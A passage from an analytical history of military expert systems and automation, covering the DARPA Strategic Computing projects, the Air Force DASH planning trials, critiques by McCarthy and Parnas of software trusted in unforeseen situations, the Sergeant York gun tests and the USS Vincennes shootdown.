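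The slow speed did not alarm the developers, who expected faster parallel computers by about 1990. In November 1989 they gave a second demonstration, with less perfect sensor data, faster programming languages and some faster machines. The Air Force had begun aiming for software that could help fly real missions within three years, but by about 1991 it was clear that this would not happen.

The expert systems sometimes gave conflicting advice because each was designed for its own objective. Suppose an enemy aircraft approaches when fuel is low. The tactics software might recommend full power to escape, while the software monitoring the aircraft recommends saving fuel. Lockheed's engineers developed a "plan and goal graph" to help the system work out what the pilot wanted. The graph links each action to the plans it could belong to, and each plan to the goals it could serve. If the pilot turns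 for home, the software can look up which goals fit the turn and hold back advice that serves other goals.

The graph did not help the software interpret the enemy's actions. Good Science Project reports that the software could not recognise certain manoeuvres or accurately predict the resulting positions. Several manoeuvres can look the same for the first few seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 metres a second covers 900 metres in three seconds, so a program that waits until it can distinguish them may give its advice too late.

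Good Science Project also quotes Banks and Lizza's conclusion that "the program often needed nonexistent technology to implement the design". They wanted more research on reasoning with uncertain information, on modelling the pilot and on development tools. They warned that engineers lacked good ways to verify such software. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and a simulator can test only a tiny fraction of them. Without a way to check the rest, the Air Force would have had trouble approving the software for an aircraft, even if it ran fast enough.

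Banks and Lizza's criticisms are credible because they concerned their own project. But the two officers also wrote that the programme was meant to advance technology by exposing such gaps, and by that standard, finding almost any missing capability counts as progress. By contrast, Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft, which built a version for attacking ground targets, had good reason to put on impressive demonstrations, because each paid half the cost of its work in the hope of an advantage in the competition for the Air Force's next fighter.

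The software never reached a combat aircraft, so the project produced no documented case of bad advice in combat. It failed because the software lacked necessary capabilities, as the engineers discovered when they tried to move from prepared simulations to the speed and uncertainty of real flight.

### DART and the claim that it repaid DARPA

The logistics planning software DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool) succeeded in a real war. Hedberg (2002) traces the idea to Ted Kral, a manager at the technology company BBN, who proposed it during the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War. The American military had to move people and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia, and planners needed to revise their schedules quickly. Developers worked directly with users and produced a prototype in about eight weeks. The US Transportation Command began using DART in 1991.

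The program dealt with a familiar kind of problem, although nobody had designed it around a conveniently chosen war. A transport plan lists what must move, where it must go, when it must arrive, and which ships and aircraft are available. The program can check the plan by arithmetic. Suppose a plan sends 12,000 tonnes of cargo through an airport in six days, and the airport can unload 1,500 tonnes a day. The airport can handle only 9,000 tonnes in that time, so the plan is 3,000 tonnes over the limit. The planner can move the extra cargo to another airport or allow eight days, then run the check again.

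A person can check each of these results without trusting the program, usually before any aircraft takes off. The results also depend much less on the enemy's intentions than a fighter pilot's next turn does. A wrong figure for the airport's capacity would still produce a bad plan, but a planner could find and correct it without rewriting the rules.

Many accounts of DART say that it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI over the previous 30 years. Hedberg attributes this claim to Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, who reportedly said that repayment took only a few months. Other accounts say the savings reached that level by 1995, or compare them with the whole US government's spending on AI. These different claims usually appear without a calculation.

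DARPA's budgets give a rough idea of how much DART would have had to save to repay the agency's AI research. The agency's computing office spent $47 million on AI and robotics in 1987. If DARPA averaged only a third of that per year over 30 years, it spent $470 million, before adjusting for inflation. At a made-up cost of $200,000 per cargo flight, DART would have had to eliminate 2,350 flights. That is conceivable in a very large deployment, but showing it would require an estimate of how many flights planners would have ordered without DART. A savings estimate from the head of the agency that paid for the research is not enough. The military's use of DART in a crisis is good evidence that it was helpful, but the repayment claim remains unproven.

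### Why FRESH and DART had an advantage

FRESH and DART both worked mainly with information about the military's own people and equipment. Their users had hours rather than seconds to use the output and could check much of it against records they already kept. The software also replaced slow work the staff had to do anyway, so it did not require a new routine. The Pilot's Associate had none of these advantages, and the Combat Action Team had to deal with events at sea as they happened.

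This comparison covers only four systems, and other differences between them could explain the results. The Navy supplied FRESH with live headquarters data, for instance, while the Combat Action Team's developers had to make up their own. A planner that depends on live data can also fail if communications fail. Neither the 90-minute figure for FRESH nor the story of DART's savings shows how well the programs worked with missing or outdated reports.

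Most of the reports came from the agencies that paid for the systems, the companies and universities that built them, or historians who had to rely partly on both. These people knew the systems best, but they also had reasons to emphasise success. Comparing plans made with and without the software, using agreed standards for a good plan, would have given much stronger evidence.

### The Air Force's planning trials since 2025

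In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of trials that made this comparison. In each DASH trial (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building AI tools for one part of an air battle manager's job, and military crews try the tools in a simulated battle. The Air Force acknowledges the risks of using large language models, which learn to generate text by training on huge collections of writing, but it does not specify in its reports which tools used them.

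Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for an Air Force command and control wing, wrote the official accounts. Her *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) describes the April 2025 trial. Crews worked through one scenario without the new software, then similar ones with it. The average decision took a seventh as long with the software, which made about as many errors as people did. But every crew did the unaided run first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The Air Force could have separated the effects of practice and the software by giving half the crews the software first.

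In the July 2025 trial, the tools had to choose the best available weapons for each target. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, again reports that the tools were about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team that led the trial, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of the software's plans would not work. Both accounts can be true if the staff's plans also contained mistakes.

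The reported speed-up depends on what people count. Breaking Defense calculated that the software was 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, put the speed-up at only 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. His figure may include more of the time people spent using the software, which would make it a better guide to how much faster a crew could act.

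In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example that the software could choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud that would make the sensor useless. An expert system with no rule about cloud would make the same mistake. The plan would look sensible to anyone who did not know the weapon well, so the crew would need an expert to catch the mistake.

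The number of plans makes checking harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. About 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, though a single correction would have raised that above 90%. At 70%, about 90 of every 300 plans would be invalid. The tools ranked their answers, so nobody had to read them all, but the top ten would still include three invalid plans on average unless the ranking placed invalid plans lower.

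Some of the trouble came from the data. A participating officer told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. The companies also struggled to combine information from different sources into a common format.

The next trial, in September 2025, covered problems in air, sea, space and cyber operations. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The staff took about 19 minutes, and the tools were up to 90% faster.

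The experiment favoured the software in several ways. It compared the best of several tools with the general performance of the staff. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had reorganised the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. A staff in a real crisis might not have time to do this.

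The Air Force also handled weather differently from the rest of the simulation, with organisers adding its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This made the September trial a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake the tools had made with cloud in July. Henley also does not say how many plans the percentages are based on. If the best tool made 30 plans and 29 were valid, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 83% and almost 100%.

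Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans was only one of 13 steps towards an order a unit could carry out. One lieutenant who took part described some of the output as "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on but not to use unchanged.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool, each from a different company. One identified objects of interest, another matched them with weapons or other resources, and the third produced plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* reports a captain's impression that their team completed five or six tasks in the time it had previously needed for one. The Air Force was still analysing the data.

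Joining tools can compound their errors. If three tools are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73% of the time. At 97% each, the figure is 91%. A crew can catch some errors between steps, but this uses up part of the time the tools save.

The July 2026 trial added changes to the rules of engagement during the simulated battle. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* gives no speed or error figures for it. The Air Force still had to move successful tools from its unclassified laboratory to the secret networks that crews would use in a war. The 2025 trials had used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, partly because security approval for new software can take months. Developers who have worked only with such substitutes may face the problem the Carnegie Mellon researchers had in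 1986, when the Navy loaded their program with facts they had never seen.

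## Theoretical arguments that coded expert knowledge would fail in unforeseen situations

While DARPA's contractors were building expert systems, several computer scientists argued that such programs would fail in situations their designers had not foreseen. They reasoned from how the programs worked, before any field results existed, so their predictions can be compared with what happened later.

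### McCarthy and the cholera patient

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called expert systems "brittle" in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) because they were hard to extend beyond their original purpose and usually did not recognise their own limitations. He blamed both problems on their lack of common sense, the everyday knowledge and reasoning that nearly everyone has.

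His main example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial blood infections and meningitis. It asked about symptoms and laboratory tests, then recommended antibiotics. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks ended.

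An engineer could fix this case by adding a rule about treating the diarrhoea, but a different fast-acting disease would need another rule. MYCIN's knowledge covered only things like bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs. It had no concept of illness or death, so it could not infer that a slow treatment is useless for a patient who is dying quickly.

MYCIN's failure with unfamiliar bacteria was less dangerous than the cholera advice. Researchers identified the cause of Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, and a doctor who typed in the name of a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". A doctor who sees that reply knows to look elsewhere, but the cholera advice looks the same as good advice.

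McCarthy accepted that MYCIN worked reasonably well if the user had common sense and understood its limits. A doctor, for example, would presumably know that the diarrhoea needed treatment. In the discussion printed with the last part of his lecture, *Common Sense Reasoning*, he said it was unclear whether MYCIN itself needed common sense, but that many other programs would be useless without it. His argument is therefore strongest against programs that act alone, or whose users lack the time or knowledge to notice a bad answer.

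### Ornstein, Smith and Suchman on the unpredictability of war

Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, of the campaign group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, applied a similar argument directly to Strategic Computing. Their article, *The "Strategic Computing Plan"*, which Computers and People (1985) reprinted, has four main premises:

1. War produces events that nobody has anticipated.
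2. Any computer system, with or without artificial intelligence, responds appropriately only to a limited range of situations.
3. People cope with the unexpected by using common sense. Someone giving a friend directions does not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre, because the friend can work it out.
4. Nobody can predict which piece of everyday knowledge a situation will require, and people rarely notice that they are using it. Engineers therefore cannot write it all down.

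The three critics concluded that unexpected events were liable to make a military system react wrongly, and that relying on such systems for critical decisions was dangerous. They doubted that people could make reliable decisions at that speed either.

Their evidence for the second premise came from American missile warning systems, which regularly gave false alarms. The causes included a rising moon, a flock of geese, a training tape that an operator loaded on the wrong drive, and a faulty chip that put random numbers into messages about approaching missiles. People had always had time to recognise the mistake. These cases are good evidence that a warning system needs a human check, but weaker evidence about expert systems, because they involved conventional software, faulty hardware and human error.

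DARPA agreed with the first premise but saw it as a reason to build more adaptable programs. Pentagon officials also told Congress that people and computers would be "collaborators in the control of complex weapon systems", according to a 1984 news report by Lloyd Schwartz. A program that works with a person does not have to handle every situation itself.

That answer suited the Pilot's Associate better than missile defence, where DARPA's plan was to rely almost completely on automated systems because there would be so little time to react. In April 1984 the *Los Angeles Times* reported an exchange about this between senators and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director. When Senator Joseph Biden raised the possibility that the president might make a mistake, Cooper replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." The discussion was heated, but the remark suggests that Cooper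 wanted computers to do more than assist.

Mark Stefik, a researcher at Xerox, was less critical. He reviewed the programme in *Strategic computing at DARPA* (1985) and found it basically sound, though perhaps overscheduled. The two judgements are compatible, because a research programme can be worthwhile before its products should be trusted in a war.

The critics' weakest inference is the one they drew from the fourth premise. Even if engineers cannot write down common sense as rules, a program might acquire it another way, such as by learning from examples.

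### Parnas on software that nobody can test in use

David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked on programs for military aircraft for more than eight years, made a different argument. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explained why he thought nobody could ever trust SDI's software.

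He began by contrasting software with most other engineering. If a bridge can carry trucks of 10 and 20 tonnes, it can almost certainly carry one of 15, because a small change in weight causes a small change in stress. But a program that correctly tracks 10 missiles and 20 missiles could still fail with 17 if that number triggers a faulty instruction. Successful software tests are therefore much weaker evidence about the cases between them, and a large program has far too many possible states for engineers to test them all.

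Parnas wrote that software becomes reliable in practice because people use it, find errors and correct them. The military flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter to make changes, and during the Vietnam War programmers left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers.

The designers of a missile defence system would not know exactly how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, or which sensors and computers would survive the first attacks. They could not test the whole system under realistic conditions, and a nuclear war would end before anyone could repair the program. Parnas argued that nobody could have good reason to believe the software would work, though he did not claim it was certain to fail. Parnas (1986), in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, added that the United States would therefore still have to depend on deterrence.

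He expected expert systems to make the problem worse. The rules that engineers collected from experts were "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate", and engineers added a new rule whenever they found a case the old ones did not handle. The resulting program's behaviour was hard to predict. Missile defence might also have no experts to learn from, because possibly nobody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

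### The defence of SDI

McCarthy disagreed with Parnas about missile defence. In an unpublished draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevented engineers from making a large program reliable without testing it in a war. This was consistent with his lecture, which had criticised expert systems for lacking common sense, because the draft defended programs that engineers would check with simulations and mathematical proofs. He wanted the simulated attacks to be more demanding than a real one.

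The draft's main example was AT&T's program for switching telephone calls. It had about 10 million instructions, the same number a government panel had estimated for SDI, and it worked when AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it end to end. But AT&T's engineers knew a great deal about telephone traffic, and callers were not trying to defeat the system.

In January 1990 an error in a software update made the switches in AT&T's long-distance network crash repeatedly for about nine hours. When one switch recovered, the messages it sent could crash its neighbours, which were running the same software. Another defence of SDI, by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was that if many small computers shared the work, a failure in one would not affect the others. The AT&T failure weakens this argument, because separate computers can fail together if their software contains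 the same mistake.

Methods for proving programs correct have improved since 1985, as McCarthy said they would. Parnas wrote that the programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long. In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines. But a proof shows only that a program does what its specification requires. If the specification is wrong about how a decoy moves, the program can be proved correct and still shoot at the decoy.

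*Computing for SDI* also argued that a defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack. This is a good argument for a limited defence, since an attacker could not know which missiles would get through. But it does not support Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons obsolete, because if a defence stopped 90% of 1,000 warheads, 100 would still reach their targets.

In a second draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), McCarthy proposed surveying earlier projects to find what share of their failures, delays and extra costs came from software. He had the impression from newspapers that hardware caused far more trouble. The survey would have been useful, but engineers could usually correct those earlier systems between missions, an opportunity Parnas said SDI would not have.

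The computer scientist and SDI critic Jacky points out in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* that the United States never built the system. Parnas's prediction about it therefore remains untested.

### Illustration: 475 rules and 30 conditions

Writing rules for every situation is difficult because there are so many possible situations. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe each situation, such as whether an aircraft is approaching and whether it has answered a signal, there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible combinations.

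If each rule tests 12 of these facts and ignores the other 18, it applies to 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. An early version of MYCIN had 475 rules, which took about 20 person-years to produce. If 475 such rules never overlapped, they would cover about 125 million combinations, or 11.6% of the total. Any overlap would reduce that share.

More rules would help, but writing them would take a lot of work. At the rate MYCIN's rules were written, the 20,000 rules that DARPA wanted for its aircraft carrier system would have taken about 840 person-years.

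A good objection to this calculation is that real situations are not spread evenly over the combinations. Many combinations never occur, and a few account for most of a staff's work. Experts naturally give engineers rules for the cases they see most often, so 11.6% of the combinations could cover 99% of peacetime cases.

If a headquarters handled 200 cases a day in peacetime and 1% fell outside the program's rules, the program would miss two a day. But an enemy has a reason to create unusual situations. If 30% of wartime cases fell outside the rules, the program would miss 60 a day, and its users could not have predicted this from its peacetime record.

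Engineers can also increase coverage by writing broader rules. A rule that tests only two facts applies to a quarter of all combinations, so four such rules could cover every situation. The program would always have an answer, but it would ignore the other 28 facts. MYCIN's rules covered the cholera patient in this sense. Coverage measures only how often a program has a rule to apply, not whether the rule gives good advice.

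### Ways to make rules less brittle

McCarthy's own remedy was a form of reasoning that could withdraw a conclusion. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels anything a program has already deduced. People do withdraw conclusions, as he showed in *Common Sense Reasoning*. If you know a friend has a car, you may decide to ask for a lift, but you change your mind when you hear the car is being repaired.

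John McCarthy's method, called circumscription, lets a program assume that things are normal unless it has information to the contrary. An engineer can state that birds fly and later add that penguins do not, without changing the first statement. This makes exceptions much easier to add, but somebody still has to know about them. The designers of DARPA's radar had not known that aircraft would split up in four directions.

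John Holland of the University of Michigan wanted programs to find new rules themselves. *Escaping Brittleness* (1986) describes his classifier systems, which represent each situation as a string of zeros and ones. A rule can ignore any position in the string. The rules compete to apply, and a rule that leads to a reward becomes stronger and passes some of the credit to the earlier rules that allowed it to apply. The program then combines parts of strong rules into new ones and drops weak rules.

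A classifier system removes the need for an expert to write every rule, but it needs many attempts and a clear measure of success. A military staff can't fight the same war thousands of times, so the system has to learn mainly in simulation. In the 1990s Robert Smith, Bruce Dike and their colleagues used a classifier system to discover manoeuvres for the X-31, an experimental fighter, in simulated combat. They used it to suggest new tactics for people to study, so its mistakes were much less dangerous than if it had been flying the aircraft.

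In 1984, at a research company in Texas, Douglas Lenat began writing common sense down as a huge collection of everyday facts and rules called Cyc. He hoped that an expert system could use this general knowledge when its specialist rules did not cover a situation. With facts such as "a dead patient cannot benefit from treatment", a medical program might have detected the error in prescribing two weeks of tetracycline to a patient who would die before the treatment ended.

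Cyc grew to more than 20 million facts and rules, and companies used it for particular jobs. But Lenat had expected it to learn mainly by reading within about a decade, and that did not happen. In the late 1990s, DARPA used Cyc in a project to answer questions about an imaginary crisis in the Persian Gulf. The testers scored the answers, gave the engineers a few days to add missing knowledge, and scored the system again. Its answers improved, which shows that the engineers could extend its knowledge fairly easily, but only after the test had revealed what was missing.

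DARPA's main effort within Strategic Computing was to find a general-purpose expert-system shell. A shell contains an inference engine and tools for storing knowledge but no rules about a subject, so developers can use it for many applications. Stanford researchers had already made one, EMYCIN, by removing the medical knowledge from MYCIN. In 1984 DARPA chose two small Californian companies to develop more powerful shells. IntelliCorp received about $1.3 million to extend its KEE (Knowledge Engineering Environment), and Teknowledge about $1.8 million for a new system called ABE.

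IntelliCorp agreed to build a shell that combined almost every feature researchers had been studying. The shell was supposed to compare hypothetical situations, explain its conclusions, plan its own work, and use default assumptions when a problem did not fit its rules. The company added some of these features to KEE, but its staff worked on separate parts and never joined them into one system. ABE was late and lacked promised features, though developers used it to prototype the Navy's CASES program and to model the Pilot's Associate.

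Jacob Schwartz, the head of DARPA's computing office, told both companies not to expect further support after their contracts ended. He thought expert systems succeeded through clever programming for particular tasks, and that the field had not found general principles that carried over from one task to another. The companies' failure was consistent with this view, but it does not prove that a general shell was impossible, because they were also inexperienced and short of money.

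Frederick Hayes-Roth, who led the work on ABE, also became more cautious. DARPA originally wanted systems with 30,000 rules. In 1987 Hayes-Roth described the goal as 10,000 or more, and by 1992 he was writing that the field still lacked a theory of how to add rules without making a program harder to understand.

Even a perfect shell would only have saved engineers from writing a new inference engine for each application. They would still have had to supply the knowledge, including the common sense that McCarthy said was missing.

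### How well the predictions fit the record

The critics were most accurate about systems that had to interpret an enemy. The Pilot's Associate had trouble with enemy manoeuvres, and its managers' worries about verifying the software matched Parnas's argument. FRESH and DART succeeded, but staff had time to check their results, which is close to the condition under which McCarthy said MYCIN was useful, so their success does not refute the critics. The ALV also lacked common sense. It kept heading for a route point that no longer mattered, which a human driver would have skipped.

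The theoretical arguments about unforeseen situations were much less useful for predicting the failures of road vision, because shadows, mud and low sun are ordinary conditions that the ALV's engineers knew about. The vehicle failed at the step before applying driving rules, when its software turned the camera image into facts about the road. An expert system such as MYCIN avoids this step because a person types in the facts. If a camera program labels a shaded ditch as road, even perfect rules for driving on roads will steer the vehicle into the ditch.

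The critics did give perception some attention. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, McCarthy wrote that a robot doctor would have to draw conclusions from a patient's appearance and that computer vision was not ready for this. The false alarms that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman described included some caused by ordinary things, such as the moon and geese. But the critics' main argument concerned situations that nobody had foreseen, and it would not have given an engineer a reason to worry more about a muddy road than about a surprise attack.

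A prediction this broad is also hard to disprove, because every system eventually encounters something its designers did not expect. The critics did not estimate how often that would happen, so they could not say whether a particular program would fail once a day or once in ten years. Few of the programs reached a battlefield, so the strongest claims about war remain largely untested.

### What large language models change

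Large language models learn much of their common sense from text, which has overturned the idea that machines can acquire it only if people write it down for them. In one older test of common sense, a machine must work out what "it" means in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." By about 2020, language models were answering more than 90% of these questions correctly, and researchers stopped treating the test as a serious obstacle. A current model will also normally advise a doctor to replace a cholera patient's lost fluids.

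The cholera answer is in any medical textbook, so it is not evidence about unforeseen situations. But Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wrote that the expert systems of their day lacked the common sense of even a small child, and nobody could reasonably say that of language models in 2026. Their fourth premise may still be right about coded rules, but it no longer supports a conclusion about machines in general.

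McCarthy's complaint that programs do not know their limits has lasted better, though newer models have improved. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that common tests encourage models to guess because a lucky guess earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing. OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on a set of difficult factual questions:

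| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers and almost the same number of correct ones, so developers can train a model to recognise more of its limits. More than half of its answers were still wrong (26 out of 48). The questions were unusually hard and both models date from 2025, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use or for the latest models.

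The Air Force's planning trials add little here because outsiders don't know which tools used language models. The software that failed to account for cloud in July 2025 had the kind of gap McCarthy described. The July 2026 trial, with its changing rules of engagement, came closer to testing how software handles the unexpected, but without published error rates it can't show how well the software did.

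Parnas's argument also applies to language models, because it does not depend on a program lacking common sense. A language model can answer thousands of test questions sensibly and then answer a slightly different one badly. Its developers can't trace the bad answer through a list of rules, as MYCIN's developers could. Better common sense should make bad answers less frequent, but a commander would still need evidence from realistic use to know how much to trust the model.

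## What operational tests, combat inquiries and experiments found about reliance on automation

Automatic air defence weapons provide field evidence to compare with the critics' arguments. They used fixed rules to decide whether a radar signal came from an aircraft or a missile, and whether to treat it as hostile. Few people called them artificial intelligence, but they are the best-investigated cases of automated judgement in the field, because the military recorded what they displayed and held inquiries when people died.

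### Automatic detection on Navy ships

In the 1960s, Navy operators watched a radar screen and marked each aircraft by hand. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory recorded the radar signals on ships in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1967 and during a Pacific exercise in 1970, then compared them with the operators' work. Bath reports in *Terrier/Tartar* that the operators' picture was incomplete even when the aircraft were detectable in the recordings. An operator could usually follow no more than six aircraft at once.

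The laboratory built an automatic detector for a single radar and tested it on the destroyer USS Somers in spring 1973. The tests showed that automatic detection was feasible but needed data from the ship's other radars and better control of false alarms.

A ship's radar has about a million opportunities a second to detect something, so an error rate of one in a million would still produce about one false detection every second. Bath warned that false tracks waste time and weapons and can eventually destroy users' confidence in the system.

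The laboratory's next system, SYS-1, controlled false alarms in three steps:

1. Electronics measured the background around each point and set a detection threshold to suit it.
2. A computer compared the strength and width of each detection with what it expected from the local sea, land, weather or jamming.
3. The computer waited for several detections that fitted the path of a real aircraft before it accepted a track. If an area still produced too many new tracks, the computer gradually made its criteria stricter there.

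Bath, who worked for the laboratory, reports that SYS-1 succeeded in tests at sea in 1978.

### The Sergeant York's official tests

The Army's Sergeant York, also called DIVAD, was an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis. It used radar and a computer to find aircraft, classify them and aim its two 40 mm cannons. The Army planned to buy 614 for about $4 billion, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the programme in August 1985 after 64 had been delivered.

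*Sergeant York* (1986), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the gun's final tests. The first, which ended in May 1985, checked under controlled conditions whether the gun met its contract specifications. It met 141 of the 163 tested, or 86%. Two of the failures involved correctly identifying certain incoming objects, but the details are classified.

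The second test, from April to June 1985, was the first attempt to measure the gun's performance in realistic combat. The Army set the criterion that a force protected by the Sergeant York should lose 27% to 36% less to air attack than one protected by the older Vulcan gun. Four groups of officials then reached different conclusions:

| Evaluators | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Army experimentation centre | Mainly more than 1,200 opportunities to engage aircraft | Ineffective |
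| Army operational test agency | Results of 30-minute trials, excluding those in which the aircraft posed no threat | Met the criterion |
| Army Secretary's office | Trial results | Significantly better than the Vulcan |
| Pentagon's operational test office | The same data as the Army | Better than the Vulcan, but inadequate protection |

There were only 51 valid trials, under widely varying conditions, so the choice of method mattered greatly. The Defense Department told GAO that the Army's final assessment was more favourable because more complete results had become available. The Pentagon's test office was new and independent of the Army, so it had less reason to defend the gun. Its director, Jack Krings, told Time that the gun was "not operationally effective" in protecting friendly forces.

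Some of the gun's problems had little to do with automated judgement. It was ready for use no more than 64% of the time, but the requirement was 90%. Helicopters also defeated it by hovering beyond its range, and Weinberger suggested in the Los Angeles Times (1985) that its cannons had been too short-ranged from the start. Stars and Stripes (1985) reports an objection that Soviet pilots could not have hit targets from six kilometres away in the cloudy, hilly parts of Europe. If that is right, the test made the gun look worse than it would have been in a European war.

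Other tests were easier than combat. Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984) reported that the DIVAD gun could not find a helicopter drone in July 1984 until the Army fitted the drone with four devices to strengthen its radar reflection. Army officers said the devices made the drone resemble larger Soviet helicopters, but an unnamed Pentagon radar expert said they went far beyond that. GAO called the results inconclusive, partly because the conditions were unrealistic. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Krings acknowledged "significant" limitations even in the June 1985 firing tests against unmanned aircraft.

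The gun also had trouble with aircraft that changed course. The general in charge of the programme told Washington Monthly that it would miss them because no computer could predict the turn. If a shell takes four seconds to arrive and the aircraft turns with a sideways acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, the aircraft will be 160 metres from the predicted point (½ × 20 × 4²). The designers knew about this limit, as they did about the ALV's trouble with shadows.

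### How crews used the Sergeant York's automatic modes

The best evidence about reliance on the gun's automation comes from a recorder that logged the crews' switch and trigger actions during the simulated battles. In *Human Factors Performance Data for Future Forward Area Air Defense Systems (FAADS)*, Babbitt, Seven and Muckler (1989) analysed 271 engagements from 15 of the trials. On average, the crews fired 16.5 seconds after a target appeared on the display, although the Army had asked for seven seconds.

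In the fully automatic mode, the system chose the most threatening target and turned the guns towards it, so the crew only had to pull the trigger. Crews used this mode in only three of the engagements, usually keeping control of the turret themselves to avoid sudden, dangerous movements. GAO separately reports that the gun had no audible alarm to warn the driver, whose head might be exposed, that the turret was turning.

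The system sometimes chose a target even when the crew had not selected the automatic mode:

| How the target was chosen | Engagements | Average time to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic mode | 3 | 6.7 seconds |
| System chose it in another mode | 43 | 7.9 seconds |
| Crew used mainly the laser or sight | 66 | 14.5 seconds |
| Crew marked it on the radar display | 155 | 19.8 seconds |

Automation was faster in these engagements, but the comparison was not a controlled experiment. The crews may have used different modes for different kinds of target, and three engagements are too few for a reliable average. The sample also excludes targets that the crews never fired at, including any that escaped while a crew was preparing to shoot.

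The system was fast, but it sometimes switched targets while the gunner was firing. Unless he was extremely alert, he would continue firing at a target he had not chosen, even though he still pulled the trigger himself.

### The latrine fan

The Sergeant York is best known for a story that it mistook a latrine fan for an aircraft. The November 1984 version in *Washington Monthly* says only that one gun "locked on to a latrine fan" during a test. It credits the story to Michael Duffy, a reporter for the trade publication *Defense Week*. Officials from Ford, which built the gun, reportedly phoned Duffy to ask him to call the fan a "building fan" or "exhaust fan" instead.

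Later versions of the story added details. The August 1985 Los Angeles Times editorial *Shooting Down a Loser* attributed it to unnamed congressional investigators and placed it in a "recent test". The editorial said the gun's sensors were looking for helicopter blades and that the gun had "presumably" blown the fan to bits. Defense Media Network's version says the gun ignored a fast drone in a later round of tests. But the story was in print by November 1984, so the event cannot have first happened in the 1985 tests.

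The error is technically plausible. The gun's radar detected movement, and a fan's blades move even when the building is still. The blade tips of a half-metre-wide fan turning 25 times a second move at about 39 metres a second, or 140 km/h. An earlier GAO document on the 1984 tests also lists a design problem with how the tracking radar locked on.

Ford's reported complaint about the wording is the best reason to believe that something happened, because the company would be expected to deny an entirely false story. But the complaint appears in a magazine article that was very hostile to the gun, and GAO's account of the test results does not mention a fan. Unlike the story about the neural network and the tanks, this one has a traceable source, but no known test report confirms it. The claim that the gun fired at the fan has even less support.

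### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined radar, computers and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's inquiry, which compared the crew's testimony with the data Aegis had recorded.

| | Aegis recordings | What key members of the crew believed |
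|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed shortly before firing | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Identification signal | Civilian | Military, linked to an F-14 fighter |

The inquiry found a likely source for the military signal. The operator had to manually set the distance at which his identification equipment received signals. He had apparently left it set on Bandar Abbas, the airliner's departure airport, which military aircraft also used. The equipment could therefore have picked up another aircraft's signal after the airliner had left.

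The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. Aegis had the correct altitude, but its large screens did not show it. The crew had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. They were also fighting Iranian gunboats, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

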